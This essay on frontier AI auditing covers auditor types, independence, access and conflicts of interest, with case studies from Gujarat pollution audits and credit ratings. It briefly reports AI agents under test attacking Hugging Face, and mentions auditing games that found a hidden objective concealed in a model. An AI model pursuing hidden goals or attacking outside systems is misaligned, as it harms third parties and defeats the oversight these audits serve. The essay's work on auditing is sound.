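# Independence and resources: what makes an auditor suitable for frontier AI

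## Frontier AI audits and who can carry them out

A frontier AI audit examines a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. The auditor checks the company's claims about the safety and security of its models, and compares the models and the company's practices with a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier AI if it is no more than a year behind the best systems on a wide range of benchmarks (standardised tests of ability). The paper distinguishes verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training, from evaluation, which measures or describes the properties of a model or an organisation. Under its definition, an audit includes both, is carried out by a third party and uses information that the company does not make public.

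*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses "audit" more loosely, to include exploratory evaluations, targeted inspections and continuous monitoring, and it counts a company's own staff as possible auditors. This looser sense is more useful for comparing auditors because it leaves open who does the work.

### What auditors examine, and in what steps

An audit of an AI company can examine its governance, its security or its models. In a governance audit, the auditor mostly reads documents that show how the company identifies and limits risks, who is responsible for which decision, where the training data came from and what happens in an emergency. A security audit tests the defences that keep outsiders away from the company's software and data, from network protection to the locks on the building. In a model audit, the auditor studies what a model can do, how it tends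 to behave and how it affects users and society. The simplest model audits are benchmarks, such as sets of multiple-choice questions. More demanding ones include adversarial tests, in which experts try to provoke harmful output, and long studies of how people use the model.

A good result on one object does not carry over to the others, because a carefully tested model is still dangerous if a thief can copy it. Brundage and colleagues warn against examining one component and drawing conclusions about the whole company. They add that a model can cause harm even if the company only uses it internally.

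Stein and colleagues divide any audit into three steps: developing the audit, collecting evidence and judging the evidence. For example, to develop a benchmark that tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the auditor decides which kinds of help would matter, writes or selects questions that capture them, and chooses how to score the answers. This requires experts in both biology and machine learning, who produce a software package. To collect evidence, engineers format the questions, connect the package to the model, run the model through the whole set and record its answers. This can take considerable effort, but most of it is routine. To judge the evidence, the auditor decides what the score means, whether more tests are necessary and what the company should fix, and then writes the report.

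Judging the results leaves the most room for discretion. A model's score on exam questions about pathogens does not establish whether the model would help a beginner in a laboratory. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, makes the more general point that it is very hard to ensure that results reveal much about a model outside the test settings.

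Different parties can carry out different steps of a frontier AI audit, as they do in other industries. For cybersecurity at American nuclear power plants, the regulator, private parties and the plant operators all help develop the audits. The regulator and the operators' staff collect the evidence, and only the regulator judges it. For radio-frequency devices such as transmitters, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, while public authorities oversee the auditors.

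### How much an auditor can see

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, as an ordinary user does. Grey-box access adds some information about how the model produced its output, such as the probabilities it assigned to each possible next word. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's internal workings, including the intermediate values it computes between input and output. Governance and security audits depend on access to offices, documents, staff and usage records.

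More access helps with some audit tasks far more than with others. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access to the audited model. Access to the model's internals was decisive for detecting whether a developer had reported the model's real answer or substituted its answer to a different input. When the task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, access mattered less than the number of queries and the size of the auditing network. For detecting lies told by four large language models, access to one layer of internal values was crucial, but access to further layers was not.

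The substitution and fairness tasks used small classifiers that Goyal and colleagues had trained for the purpose, so the results are weak evidence about frontier systems. It is safer to conclude that the access an auditor needs depends on the task. An earlier auditing game cited by Goyal and colleagues supports this conclusion for hidden behaviour. A team with a model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its training data found an objective concealed in the model, while a team that could only query the model did not.

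### Four types of auditor

A public body is a government institution that audits companies itself or supervises other auditors. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tests frontier models before their release. According to Brundage and colleagues, the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems in their tests that the developers addressed before release.

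Publicly appointed auditors are private firms, universities or non-profits that a public body selects for an audit. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, gets some of its expertise this way, through a tender. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the tender's value at €9.08 million, split into six lots, five of them for specific risks. The lot for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats went to a group led by the research organisation FAR.AI. According to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the group will supply descriptions of possible threats, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models.

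Company-chosen auditors are private auditors whom the audited company selects and, in most cases, pays. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named three such organisations, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It gave its outside assessors early versions of its o3 model and candidates for the final release. It also named the British and American government institutes in the same answer, so a company may well work with public and private testers at the same time.

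Internal auditors are employees of the company they audit. OpenAI evaluates its models under its own Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for dangerous capabilities, and describes outside evaluations as a supplement to that work in *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In other industries, however, internal audit involves more than testing by a company's safety team. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes adapting established audit practice from other high-stakes industries to cover more than tests of individual models. It treats the audit function as separate from the safety teams and from oversight by the board.

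These types describe a relationship in a given audit, so one organisation can fall under more than one of them. For example, the non-profit SecureBio belongs to the FAR.AI group, and SecureBio (2026) reports that the AI Office chose it to develop evaluations of biological threats. NPR reported that SecureBio also tested OpenAI's Astra model before its public release, on terms agreed with OpenAI. SecureBio has the same knowledge of biology in both roles, but a different organisation appointed it in each, so it might be reluctant to displease a different organisation in each.

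Stein and colleagues compare the types of auditor by four characteristics. Independence means having no conflicts of interest, such as those that arise when the audited company selects or pays the auditor, and being oriented to the public interest. Resources are the auditor's staff, money, computing power and other means, and how flexibly it can use them. Competence is skill and experience in the kind of audit required, and access is how much of the evidence the auditor can reach. No type fully meets all four. The most independent auditors tend to expand slowly, while a market of auditors chosen by the companies they audit can grow quickly but gives each auditor a reason to keep its client happy.

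Choosing among these auditors became a practical matter for companies and legislators in 2026. There is now fairly wide agreement that outsiders should examine frontier AI, but much less on which outsiders. Following a series of incidents with AI systems, several leading developers said they would let in more outside evaluators. On 18 September more than 100 signatories set out conditions for such arrangements in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which lists independence from the companies first. On 29 September executives of six companies signed a White House document containing a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted by NPR. In November OpenAI named four organisations of its own choosing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER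 Act, would place outside evaluators inside the companies. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) lists who would license the auditors and who would pay them among the questions for the next Congress.

### A logic for choosing the auditor

Stein and Gandhi wrote their study with Theresa Kriecherbauer, Amin Oueslati and Robert Trager, and presented it in 2024 at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. They started from the work of the economist Claude Ménard, whose *The Economics of Hybrid Organizations* (2004) covers arrangements that are neither a pure market nor a single organisation, such as franchises and alliances between firms. From this literature they took the idea that no form of governance is best everywhere, and that a form works well when it suits how uncertain a transaction is, what it costs to carry out,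 and how specialised the assets it requires are.

In auditing, uncertainty refers to how well anyone understands the risk. Transaction costs cover the expense of checking a company's claims, the sensitivity of the information involved, and the harm that outsiders might suffer, which is the reason for auditing at all. Specialised assets are rare skills. Stein and colleagues added two conditions from theories of regulation: how much attention the public pays to an industry, and how large and concentrated its market is. In their framework, these seven conditions make up the demand for auditing, and the four characteristics of auditors make up the supply.

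They then looked at nine existing regimes, drawn from critical sectors with a high speed of innovation:

- airworthiness certification of civil aircraft
- authorisation of radio-frequency devices
- regulatory approval of medical software
- audits of public companies' annual reports
- monitoring of risk in financial securities
- cybersecurity of nuclear power plants
- cybersecurity of defence contractors
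- cybersecurity of electricity grids
- audits of large online platforms

The platform regime is part of EU law, and the other eight regimes are American. The researchers rated each regime's conditions as high, medium or low and ranked how much public bodies take part in the auditing. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where the stakes were high and a few firms dominated the market.

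From this pattern they derived a three-step procedure for policymakers. The policymaker first assesses criticality, meaning how much the audit needs independence, given the possible harm to outsiders, the uncertainty of the risk, the cost of verification and the sensitivity of the information. A critical audit should go to a public body or a publicly appointed auditor. Company-chosen auditors are acceptable only where the risks are well understood and the test procedure is standardised. The second step is to consider efficiency, by asking who already has the necessary resources, competence and access or could build them at reasonable cost. If there are many audits to do and the auditors need no sensitive information, private parties may do them. Finally, the policymaker chooses the type of auditor that has the characteristics that matter most for the audit.

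The most suitable auditor differs between nuclear cybersecurity and radio devices. A failure at a nuclear plant could be catastrophic, the information is restricted and there are few operators, so a public auditor's greater independence outweighs its slowness. A faulty radio device does comparatively little damage, and the devices are so numerous and varied that a public authority would have trouble keeping up if it examined every one itself.

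For frontier AI, Stein and colleagues recommend direct public involvement in grey-box and white-box model tests for critical risks, such as those to national security. They would leave governance audits, most security audits and black-box benchmarks to private auditors under public supervision. The biological weapons benchmark has features of both groups. It needs only black-box access and runs largely automatically, which suits a private auditor, but it concerns national security and its questions could be sensitive. One solution may be for a public body to control the questions and judge the answers while a private firm runs the test.

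Brundage and colleagues also want auditors free of commercial influence, but they doubt that governments alone will have enough expertise, capacity and agility. They would therefore give most of the work to private auditors, both for-profit and non-profit, and they propose an "auditor of auditors" to hold them to account. Much of the disagreement over who should do the audits is about whether it is easier to make private auditors independent or to make public bodies quick and well staffed.

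The nine cases cannot settle that dispute. Stein and colleagues state that their study describes existing regimes, does not directly measure how effective they are and establishes no causal link. They take from Ménard the assumption that a well-matched auditor is an effective one, and their comparison gives a badly designed regime the same weight as a good one. The association between high stakes and public auditing would also appear if legislators created agencies for industries that frighten the public, whether or not those agencies audit better than private firms would. The researchers mention politics and history among the forces that shaped the regimes. They also concede that the cut-offs between high, medium and low are somewhat arbitrary and depend on the cases they picked.

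Their profiles of the auditors are also idealised. Publicly appointed auditors rank high on independence because they could be independent, but in practice many also sell consulting services, which creates conflicts of interest. The study also omits what follows an audit, such as publication of the findings and penalties for the company, for brevity. An auditor can therefore suit an audit by these criteria and still have no way to make the company act on the report.

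## What it means for an auditor to be independent

An auditor is independent when its findings do not depend on what the audited company, or anyone else with a stake in the result, wants them to be. If the company had hoped for the opposite result, an independent auditor would have run the same tests and published the same conclusions. Independence is specific to each audit and each interested party, so an auditor can be independent of the company it examines and still depend on a government, a donor or a rival company.

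Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, offer a definition that is easier to apply. They call an evaluation independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or the provider of the testing infrastructure. They then ask whether evaluators can choose what to test without a provider's approval, publish without restriction, continue testing as new models come out, and try hard to make a model fail without risking their access.

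Adan and colleagues also count the ability to run and repeat tests, and the means to keep doing so over time, as necessary conditions of independence. Stein and colleagues treat these as resources instead. Their division is more useful for choosing an auditor because the two defects have different remedies. More money can fix a lack of resources, but an auditor beholden to its client needs different terms. A shortage of resources can still lead to a lack of independence, as when an auditor borrows computing power from the company it examines.

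### Third parties, objectivity and competence

A third party is someone outside the company, and is not necessarily independent, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. At a workshop described by Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, Rumman Chowdhury of the organisation Humane Intelligence criticised companies that write and grade their own tests, and said that third-party evaluators can be more independent. They can, because they do not owe their salaries and careers to the company's managers. But a law firm that a company hires is also a third party, and nobody expects it to be neutral about its client.

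The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says third-party assessments can add "robust methodological independence". A second team that uses its own methods may well catch errors that the company's team missed, even if the company selects and pays it. But methodological independence doesn't ensure that the team would report a finding the company wanted to keep quiet.

An objective auditor weighs the evidence without bias. Independence concerns the interests and pressures that could bias its judgement. An evaluator with no ties to any company may still lack objectivity if, for example, it is so convinced that AI will be catastrophic that it reads every ambiguous result as alarming. Conversely, an employee may be objective about their employer's product. Outsiders can rarely observe objectivity, so rules for auditors mostly deal with relationships, such as who pays whom.

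Competence is also distinct from independence. The American Evaluation Association, a professional body for evaluators, treats competence and integrity as separate principles and puts the disclosure of conflicts of interest under integrity. In frontier AI, competence and independence can be hard to find together, because many of the people who best understand the most capable models learned about them at the companies that build them. Miles Brundage, for example, was OpenAI's policy chief before he founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent audits.

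### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditors distinguish between independence in fact and independence in appearance. Independence in fact is a state of mind in which the auditor reaches a conclusion without giving in to influences that would compromise its judgement. An auditor is independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew all the relevant circumstances would see no good reason to doubt its judgement. An accountant who owns shares in a client may examine the accounts honestly, and so be independent in fact, but would still not be independent in appearance.

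The appearance of independence matters because people rely on audits for things they cannot check themselves. An investor or regulator who reads that a model is safe cannot know whether the auditor was impartial, and so has to judge by the auditor's circumstances. If those circumstances suggest a conflict of interest, even an honest audit loses much of its value. An auditor can also appear independent without being so. It may have no shares, gifts or family ties to disclose, and still soften a paragraph because it wants the company to invite it back.

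The same distinction turns up outside accounting. The American Evaluation Association's principles cover both actual conflicts of interest and the appearance of them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on evaluators who work inside AI companies, warns that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the assessment's independence or its perceived credibility.

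### How a private auditor loses its independence

If the audited company selects the auditor, a strict auditor has reason to fear that the company will pick someone else. Selection can also distort results without pressuring any auditor. If ten honest auditors read borderline evidence differently and the company hires the most lenient, the public gets a lenient report. Brundage and colleagues call this practice shopping for favourable auditors.

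An auditor has an incentive to please whoever pays it, and economists have measured this effect in experiments on industrial auditors. The incentive is strongest when the fee depends on the result or when one client provides most of the auditor's income. The company that pays the auditor often chooses it too, but lawmakers could separate the two roles. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on private bodies that would evaluate AI, recommends that legislators make companies fund their evaluations without letting them choose the evaluator.

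The hope of repeat work can influence an auditor even when the company has paid for the current audit in full and in advance. This threat to independence is likely to be serious in frontier AI because only a few companies need such audits. A specialist in frontier models who loses one of five clients may have to dismiss staff, while an accountant with hundreds of clients can lose one with little effect.

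Selling other services to the audited company creates two problems. If the auditor earns far more from consulting than from auditing, it can lose the more valuable contract by writing a harsh audit report. It may also have to examine its own work. A firm that helped a company write its safety policy will be reluctant to conclude a year later that the policy is inadequate.

An auditor who owns shares in the audited company loses money if a critical report delays a product or frightens investors. Shares in a competitor create the opposite incentive, to find more fault than the evidence supports. Audit staff who used to work at an AI company and kept their shares in it face the same incentives.

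A conflict of interest over future employment is harder to detect, because the company does not have to offer anything. The evaluator only has to know that AI companies pay well and want to work for one some day. Past employment can also bias an evaluator, through loyalty to former colleagues or, in some cases, resentment of them.

Auditors disagree about whether money from a company's employees should count as money from the company. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reported that AVERI has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage presented these donors as insiders who want more accountability. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, does not accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Such employees may well be sincere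 critics, but many also hold shares in their employer, so METR's rule better protects the appearance of independence.

### Access and publication

Relying on the company for continued access threatens an auditor's independence more in AI than in financial auditing. The law usually gives financial auditors a right to see the client's books, whereas AI evaluators mostly need the developer's permission. Adan and colleagues review earlier research which found that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or receiving legal threats. They also cite Whittaker (2021), who argued that researchers who rely on the industry's infrastructure come under pressure to avoid findings that might endanger future access, even when nobody censors them.

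To find out how common such dependence is, Adan and colleagues examined documents from twelve evaluation projects about AI in Africa, dated November 2022 to December 2025. They recorded who decided what each project tested and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and model access. Evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. This is partly because one of the researchers' criteria for independence was whether an evaluator could act without putting its infrastructure at risk. The study is therefore better evidence of how widespread dependence is than of whether it has distorted any findings.

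A company that controls publication can undermine an otherwise independent audit. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. A company could allow every test the auditor wants, then remove the worst result from the report or delay the report until the model has been on sale for months. If companies only let favourable reports appear, even someone who reads them all will get an overly positive impression.

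### Pressures on public bodies

A public auditor does not have to win clients, but it answers to a government. Ministers can appoint its director, set its budget and tell it which risks to study. The government may prefer a mild report if it hopes to attract investment from AI companies or uses their models itself, and a harsh one if it is in a dispute with a company. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues require auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence.

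There is much less evidence about political pressure on AI evaluators than about financial conflicts. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* distinguishes financial, political and ideological conflicts of interest. Evaluators can help address financial conflicts by disclosing them or by withdrawing from the case. The paper describes political and ideological conflicts as harder to identify and contain, and calls for research on when and why evaluators give in to them. Political pressure is hard to disclose when it comes as a hint in a phone call from a minister's office, because it leaves no document comparable to a list of shareholdings.

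Public bodies also lose staff to the industry they examine, which can give outsiders a reason to doubt their independence. An official who hopes to join an AI company next year has a reason to avoid making enemies there. The same hope could make other officials stricter, since a company might want to hire the examiner who found the most flaws in its models.

Other public agencies manage these risks through ordinary administrative rules. The European Food Safety Authority has an independence policy approved by its management board, and EU staff and financial regulations add further rules. The European Parliament's yearly resolutions on the agency's budget also include a section on conflicts of interest. An AI institute could adopt similar rules without waiting for research on AI.

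### Proposed safeguards

Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards against most of these threats. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. People who move between the industry and an auditor would have to observe a cooling-off period. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. Auditors should be able to define the audit criteria themselves instead of confirming an approach the company has already selected. The company should be able to correct factual errors at set points, but not to influence the conclusions.

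Disclosure is the easiest of these safeguards to adopt, and it has wide support. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, includes potential conflicts of interest in the minimum that evaluators should report. *Audit Cards* (2025) notes that researchers have long considered such disclosures important for academic integrity, and that auditor independence remains a concern in AI. But disclosure doesn't remove the conflict. Readers who learn that the company paid for an audit have reason to be somewhat sceptical, but they can't tell how much to discount the findings.

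Stronger safeguards of independence have greater drawbacks. A cooling-off period keeps experienced people out of a field that has few of them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests rotating evaluators, because people who repeatedly examine the same company can become too familiar with it or come to share its outlook. But each new evaluator has to spend time learning company systems that the previous one already knew.

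The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, has a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1 (Stosz et al., 2025). As Adan and colleagues summarise it, AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for access, resources, analytic autonomy and transparent methods. Evaluators should at least be able to give the model open-ended queries, and ideally see its internal workings. They should have enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. They should control the scope and methods of the evaluation and how the results are presented.

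SecureBio, which helped to develop AEF-1, has published its rules for applying the standard. To avoid conflicts of interest, it never accepts funding that depends on the results, and it lets no AI developer control its assessments through money or organisational ties. It does ask some for-profit firms to cover the cost of an assessment, and it discloses in its public reports whether it received funding. SecureBio evidently considers payment by the audited company compatible with the standard, provided that the payment gives the company no influence over the assessment.

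SecureBio's rules on publication are stricter than its rules on payment. Developers see a report in advance and can ask for confidential business information to be removed, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable results. If SecureBio withholds something, it says whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. It also states publicly when it considers its access to a model insufficient. These are SecureBio's own statements, and outsiders who have not seen its contracts cannot check most of them.

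AEF-1 and the proposals of Brundage and colleagues address different stages of an audit. AEF-1 mainly protects evaluators once they are at work, so an evaluator could follow it fully and still have been hired for a reputation for leniency. As Adan and colleagues note, it also assumes that the evaluator has enough access to begin an assessment. Brundage and colleagues also want to regulate how companies choose their auditors, and to create a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

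### Independence and the four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). In an AAL-1 audit, which reflects the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. An AAL-2 auditor uses more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the company more fully. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the auditor takes still less for granted. An AAL-4 auditor should be able to rule out that the company has deceived it in any way that matters.

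The paper recommends that all frontier AI be audited at AAL-1 to begin with, and that the most advanced developers move up to AAL-2 soon. Audits at the two highest levels are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons.

The assurance levels describe how far the auditor has to trust the company. Readers also have to trust the auditor, and doubts about either one limit how credible the audit can be. An examination that could expose an elaborate deception is of little use if readers suspect that the auditor would keep quiet about it. Independence requirements should therefore be stricter at higher levels of assurance.

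At AAL-1, disclosing conflicts may be enough, because the report's claims are modest and readers who know about the auditor's ties can discount those claims further. An AAL-2 auditor also has to judge how the company is run, which may mean criticising people whom its staff know personally or hope to work for. This is a good reason to require cooling-off periods and diversified revenue, meaning income from enough sources that the auditor could afford to lose any one client.

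At the highest levels, the auditor has to convince people who think the company may be lying. That would be difficult if the company were paying the auditor, so the money should come from another source. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes one option, a common fund that frontier AI companies would pay into jointly and the Frontier Model Forum would help set up. This would make an auditor less dependent on any one company, but the money would still come from the industry.

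### METR's report on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then enlisted METR and Redwood Research to write an independent assessment of part of the incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The assessment is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher under contract to METR worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and later invited them back twice. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation would cover.

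METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. METR says it is funded mainly by donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses a significant amount of free model access. In their study, Adan and colleagues count a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control, but credits from a provider as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them.

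METR published the report itself. The two organizations had agreed at the outset that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to thirty. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR responded by making corrections and changing the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

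A footnote in METR's report bears directly on independence in fact. METR writes that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it knew the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future. These considerations affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but METR stands by its substantive claims and conclusions.

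METR was under the pressure that Whittaker described, and reported it. Its motive was partly public-spirited, since everyone benefits if companies continue to let outsiders in after accidents. But by the definition at the start of this section, the wording of the report was not fully independent of OpenAI, even if the conclusions were. As for independence in appearance, the footnote gives readers a reason for doubt but also suggests that METR is candid about its own weaknesses.

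In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's own investigation was outside METR's scope, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. METR has since asked for more than it received in that case. It wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*).

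### A government institute with voluntary access

An institute such as the UK AI Security Institute passes most of the tests of independence that private auditors find difficult. The state pays its staff, and it does not need fees from AI companies. But if it has no legal right to examine a model before release, it depends on the developer's goodwill, much as METR does. A developer that dislikes one report can provide the next model late, with less access, or not at all.

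Under an arrangement involving the US government's AI Safety Institute (USAISI), developers could also control what the government learned. Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, described the arrangement in *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI*. Developers could volunteer to have Scale AI test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the institute. If they shared mostly good results, even an institute with impartial staff would get a flattering picture of the industry.

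A public institute can also depend on other institutes. Adan and colleagues recorded what each of the ten members of an international network of AI safety institutes did in the network's three published joint testing exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing and prepared test data in Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran any models. It may have been able to, but if not, it had to take the leading institutes' results on trust.

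### An internal team that reports to the board

An internal audit team is not a third party, but it can be more or less independent of the managers whose work it examines. Development banks have long had units that evaluate the banks' own projects. The Evaluation Cooperation Group, a network of these units, has criteria for judging how independent they are. Under these criteria, the rules for hiring, dismissing, reviewing and paying the head of a unit should ensure independence from operational management. Evaluators should keep their jobs as long as they perform well, are competent and have work to do.

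In an AI company, this would mean that the board, not the executive in charge of releasing models, appoints the head of internal audit and sets that person's pay. This addresses a problem Brundage and colleagues describe, in which managers press safety teams to narrow their work or approve a model early to meet a release date. It does much less against groupthink, which the paper also mentions, because the auditors still work among colleagues who share the company's outlook. The board also wants the company to succeed, and employees who own shares benefit if it does.

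An internal team can therefore be independent of management but not of the company. Such a team can help a board find out what its managers have left out. The public may benefit most from the records the team leaves for an outside auditor. *Independent Evaluations*, from the US government's telecommunications agency (NTIA), quotes an IBM proposal that companies document their assessments of high-risk uses in detail, keep the documents for a minimum period and make them auditable.

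## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Researchers have measured how much auditors' reports change when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, mostly in industries where someone can check the findings against the facts. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial of pollution auditors in India, and laboratory experiments and studies of credit ratings add to it. There is very little evidence from AI.

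### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1995 farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat sued the state government over factories dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The Gujarat High Court responded by requiring heavily polluting plants to have yearly outside audits, as 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) recounts. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and to the state's pollution regulator.

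Under the scheme's rules, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any auditor that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000.

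Together with the regulator, the researchers tested a different system over two years, 2009 and 2010. They included all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly placed about half of them under new rules with four parts:

- The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the result.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, which covered the average cost and left a small profit.
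- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same spot in the plant, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the trial, the colleges also re-checked a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

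Under the old system, auditors filed many false reports. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, they reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. When the colleges measured the same plants, only 19% of readings fell in that band and 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

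The new system cut such false reports by about 80%, though auditors still placed too many plants just below the limit for suspended particles. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This is the most important result for choosing AI auditors, because it shows that the terms auditors work under can change what they report, even when the people, skills and certificates are the same.

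The plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, though the estimate is about a third smaller if the most extreme readings are capped. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of plants within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits therefore reduced pollution mainly where a bad result was likely to be punished.

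### What each part of the reform contributed

The trial tested the four parts as one package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they argue that some would hardly work alone. If a central pool pays a fixed fee but the plant still chooses the auditor, the plant can look for a lenient one. If a lottery assigns the auditor but the fee is too low, the auditor cannot afford to take the measurements. An auditor who is paid more but never re-checked can simply keep the extra money, or take a bribe as well. Re-checks give only weak incentives if a reputation for leniency still brings in clients.

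The timing of the bonuses provides some separate evidence on incentive pay. During the first year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new system gradually fell, probably because the plants were becoming cleaner. When the bonuses began at the start of the second year, reported pollution suddenly rose by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the other plants. This suggests that the bonuses made the auditors more accurate. But the bonuses began at all the plants under the new system at once, so this conclusion holds only if nothing else changed for those plants at the same time.

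The evidence on re-checks is more tentative. Auditors who had recently seen one of their clients re-checked became more accurate at plants under the old system, where they had not expected re-checks. There is no separate evidence for random assignment or central payment, the two parts that proposals for AI copy most often.

In 2015, Gujarat adopted only part of the package tested in the trial. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network behind the trial, new software assigns auditors at random, so neither they nor the regulator's officials can influence who audits which plant. The plants pay a fixed price. But 3ie found that on-site re-checks had still not begun by 2019, and that officials were reading through the audit reports instead. 3ie was given no explanation, but names a shortage of staff or money and the influence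 of existing auditors as possible reasons. The 80% figure therefore applies only to the trial, and there is no comparable measurement of auditors' honesty under the reduced version.

Duflo and colleagues acknowledge other limits to the trial. It lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking. The results also may not hold in other sectors or countries. The researchers roughly estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but they describe these numbers as far from definitive.

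### Credit ratings for valued clients

Auditing an AI company is more like rating credit than measuring pollution, because it requires judgement. A rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Until the 1970s investors paid for ratings, but today the three largest agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, charge the issuers whose debt they rate. An agency typically earns its fee only if it issues the rating, so an issuer that expects a poor rating from one agency can hire another instead.

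Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured debt ratings*, examined whether rating agencies gave more favorable ratings to issuers that brought them more business. They studied structured debt, which a bank creates by bundling mortgages or other loans and selling the bundle in slices of differing risk. Their sample from 1999 to 2011 includes 1,404 pairings of a deal with an agency that rated it, and more than 6,500 ratings of individual slices. Most of the deals were European.

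For each pair, they calculated how much of this business the issuer and the agency did together in a year. They also combined the ratings of all slices in a deal into a single number, the extra interest that investors usually demand for debt with such ratings, so a lower number means a better rating. They adjusted for lasting differences between issuers and for differences in risk, such as how many of the underlying loans were overdue and how much cash the issuer held in reserve. When shared business was one standard deviation higher, the rating number was lower by 41% of the sample average.

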